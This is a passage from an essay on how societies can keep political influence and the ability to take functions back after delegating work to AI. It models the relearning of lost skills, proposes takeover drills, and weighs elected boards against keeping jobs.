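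d*H*/d*t* = α*H*(1 − *H*)

where α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 a year, people who have kept half their capability need about 4.4 years to reach 90%. Those who have kept 1% need 13.6 years, and those who have kept 0.1% need 18.2. Real people could learn faster from books, foreign experts or AI tutors, but a country might not find foreign experts if every country had delegated the same work.

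None of the starting points in that calculation meets a two-year limit, so a government would have to test whether it could take a function back before giving it to AI. It could run a drill in which people take over the tax office for a month, and repeat it every year after the handoff. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision making and maintain the expertise they would need. The drill would be expensive and inconvenient, which would tempt governments to cancel it in a busy year.

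### Whether protecting influence means keeping jobs

One objection is that measures like these would keep people in roles that AI could fill better. Suppose a country's doctors make a million diagnoses a year and get 5% wrong, while an AI system would get 2% wrong. A law that reserved diagnosis for doctors would cause 30,000 extra errors a year, and few patients would accept those errors to protect their political influence.

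But people can keep their influence without holding every job. The AI system could make most of the diagnoses while an elected board decided what the hospitals should aim for and kept the power to replace the system. If doctors diagnosed 5% of patients to maintain their skills, they would make 1,500 extra errors instead of 30,000, and fewer still if the AI checked their answers before treatment began. The council could likewise have let AI process applications in an afternoon and kept three clerks to decide a sample by hand.

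Developers could also build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. Douglas would like tests that reward models for working well with a person, partly to lengthen the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone. A commenter saw little benefit in this, since full automation would presumably follow soon after and more useful AI would attract more investment. Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come eventually, but thought the period before it was a particularly good time to get useful things done.

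The elected board is still a weaker protection than the jobs it replaces. Hospitals that need thousands of doctors have to listen to them, even if no law requires it. A board has only the powers the law gives it, and a legislature that found it inconvenient could abolish it without closing any wards. A plan that gave up the jobs would have to give the board another way to defend itself, such as ownership of the hospitals' machines.
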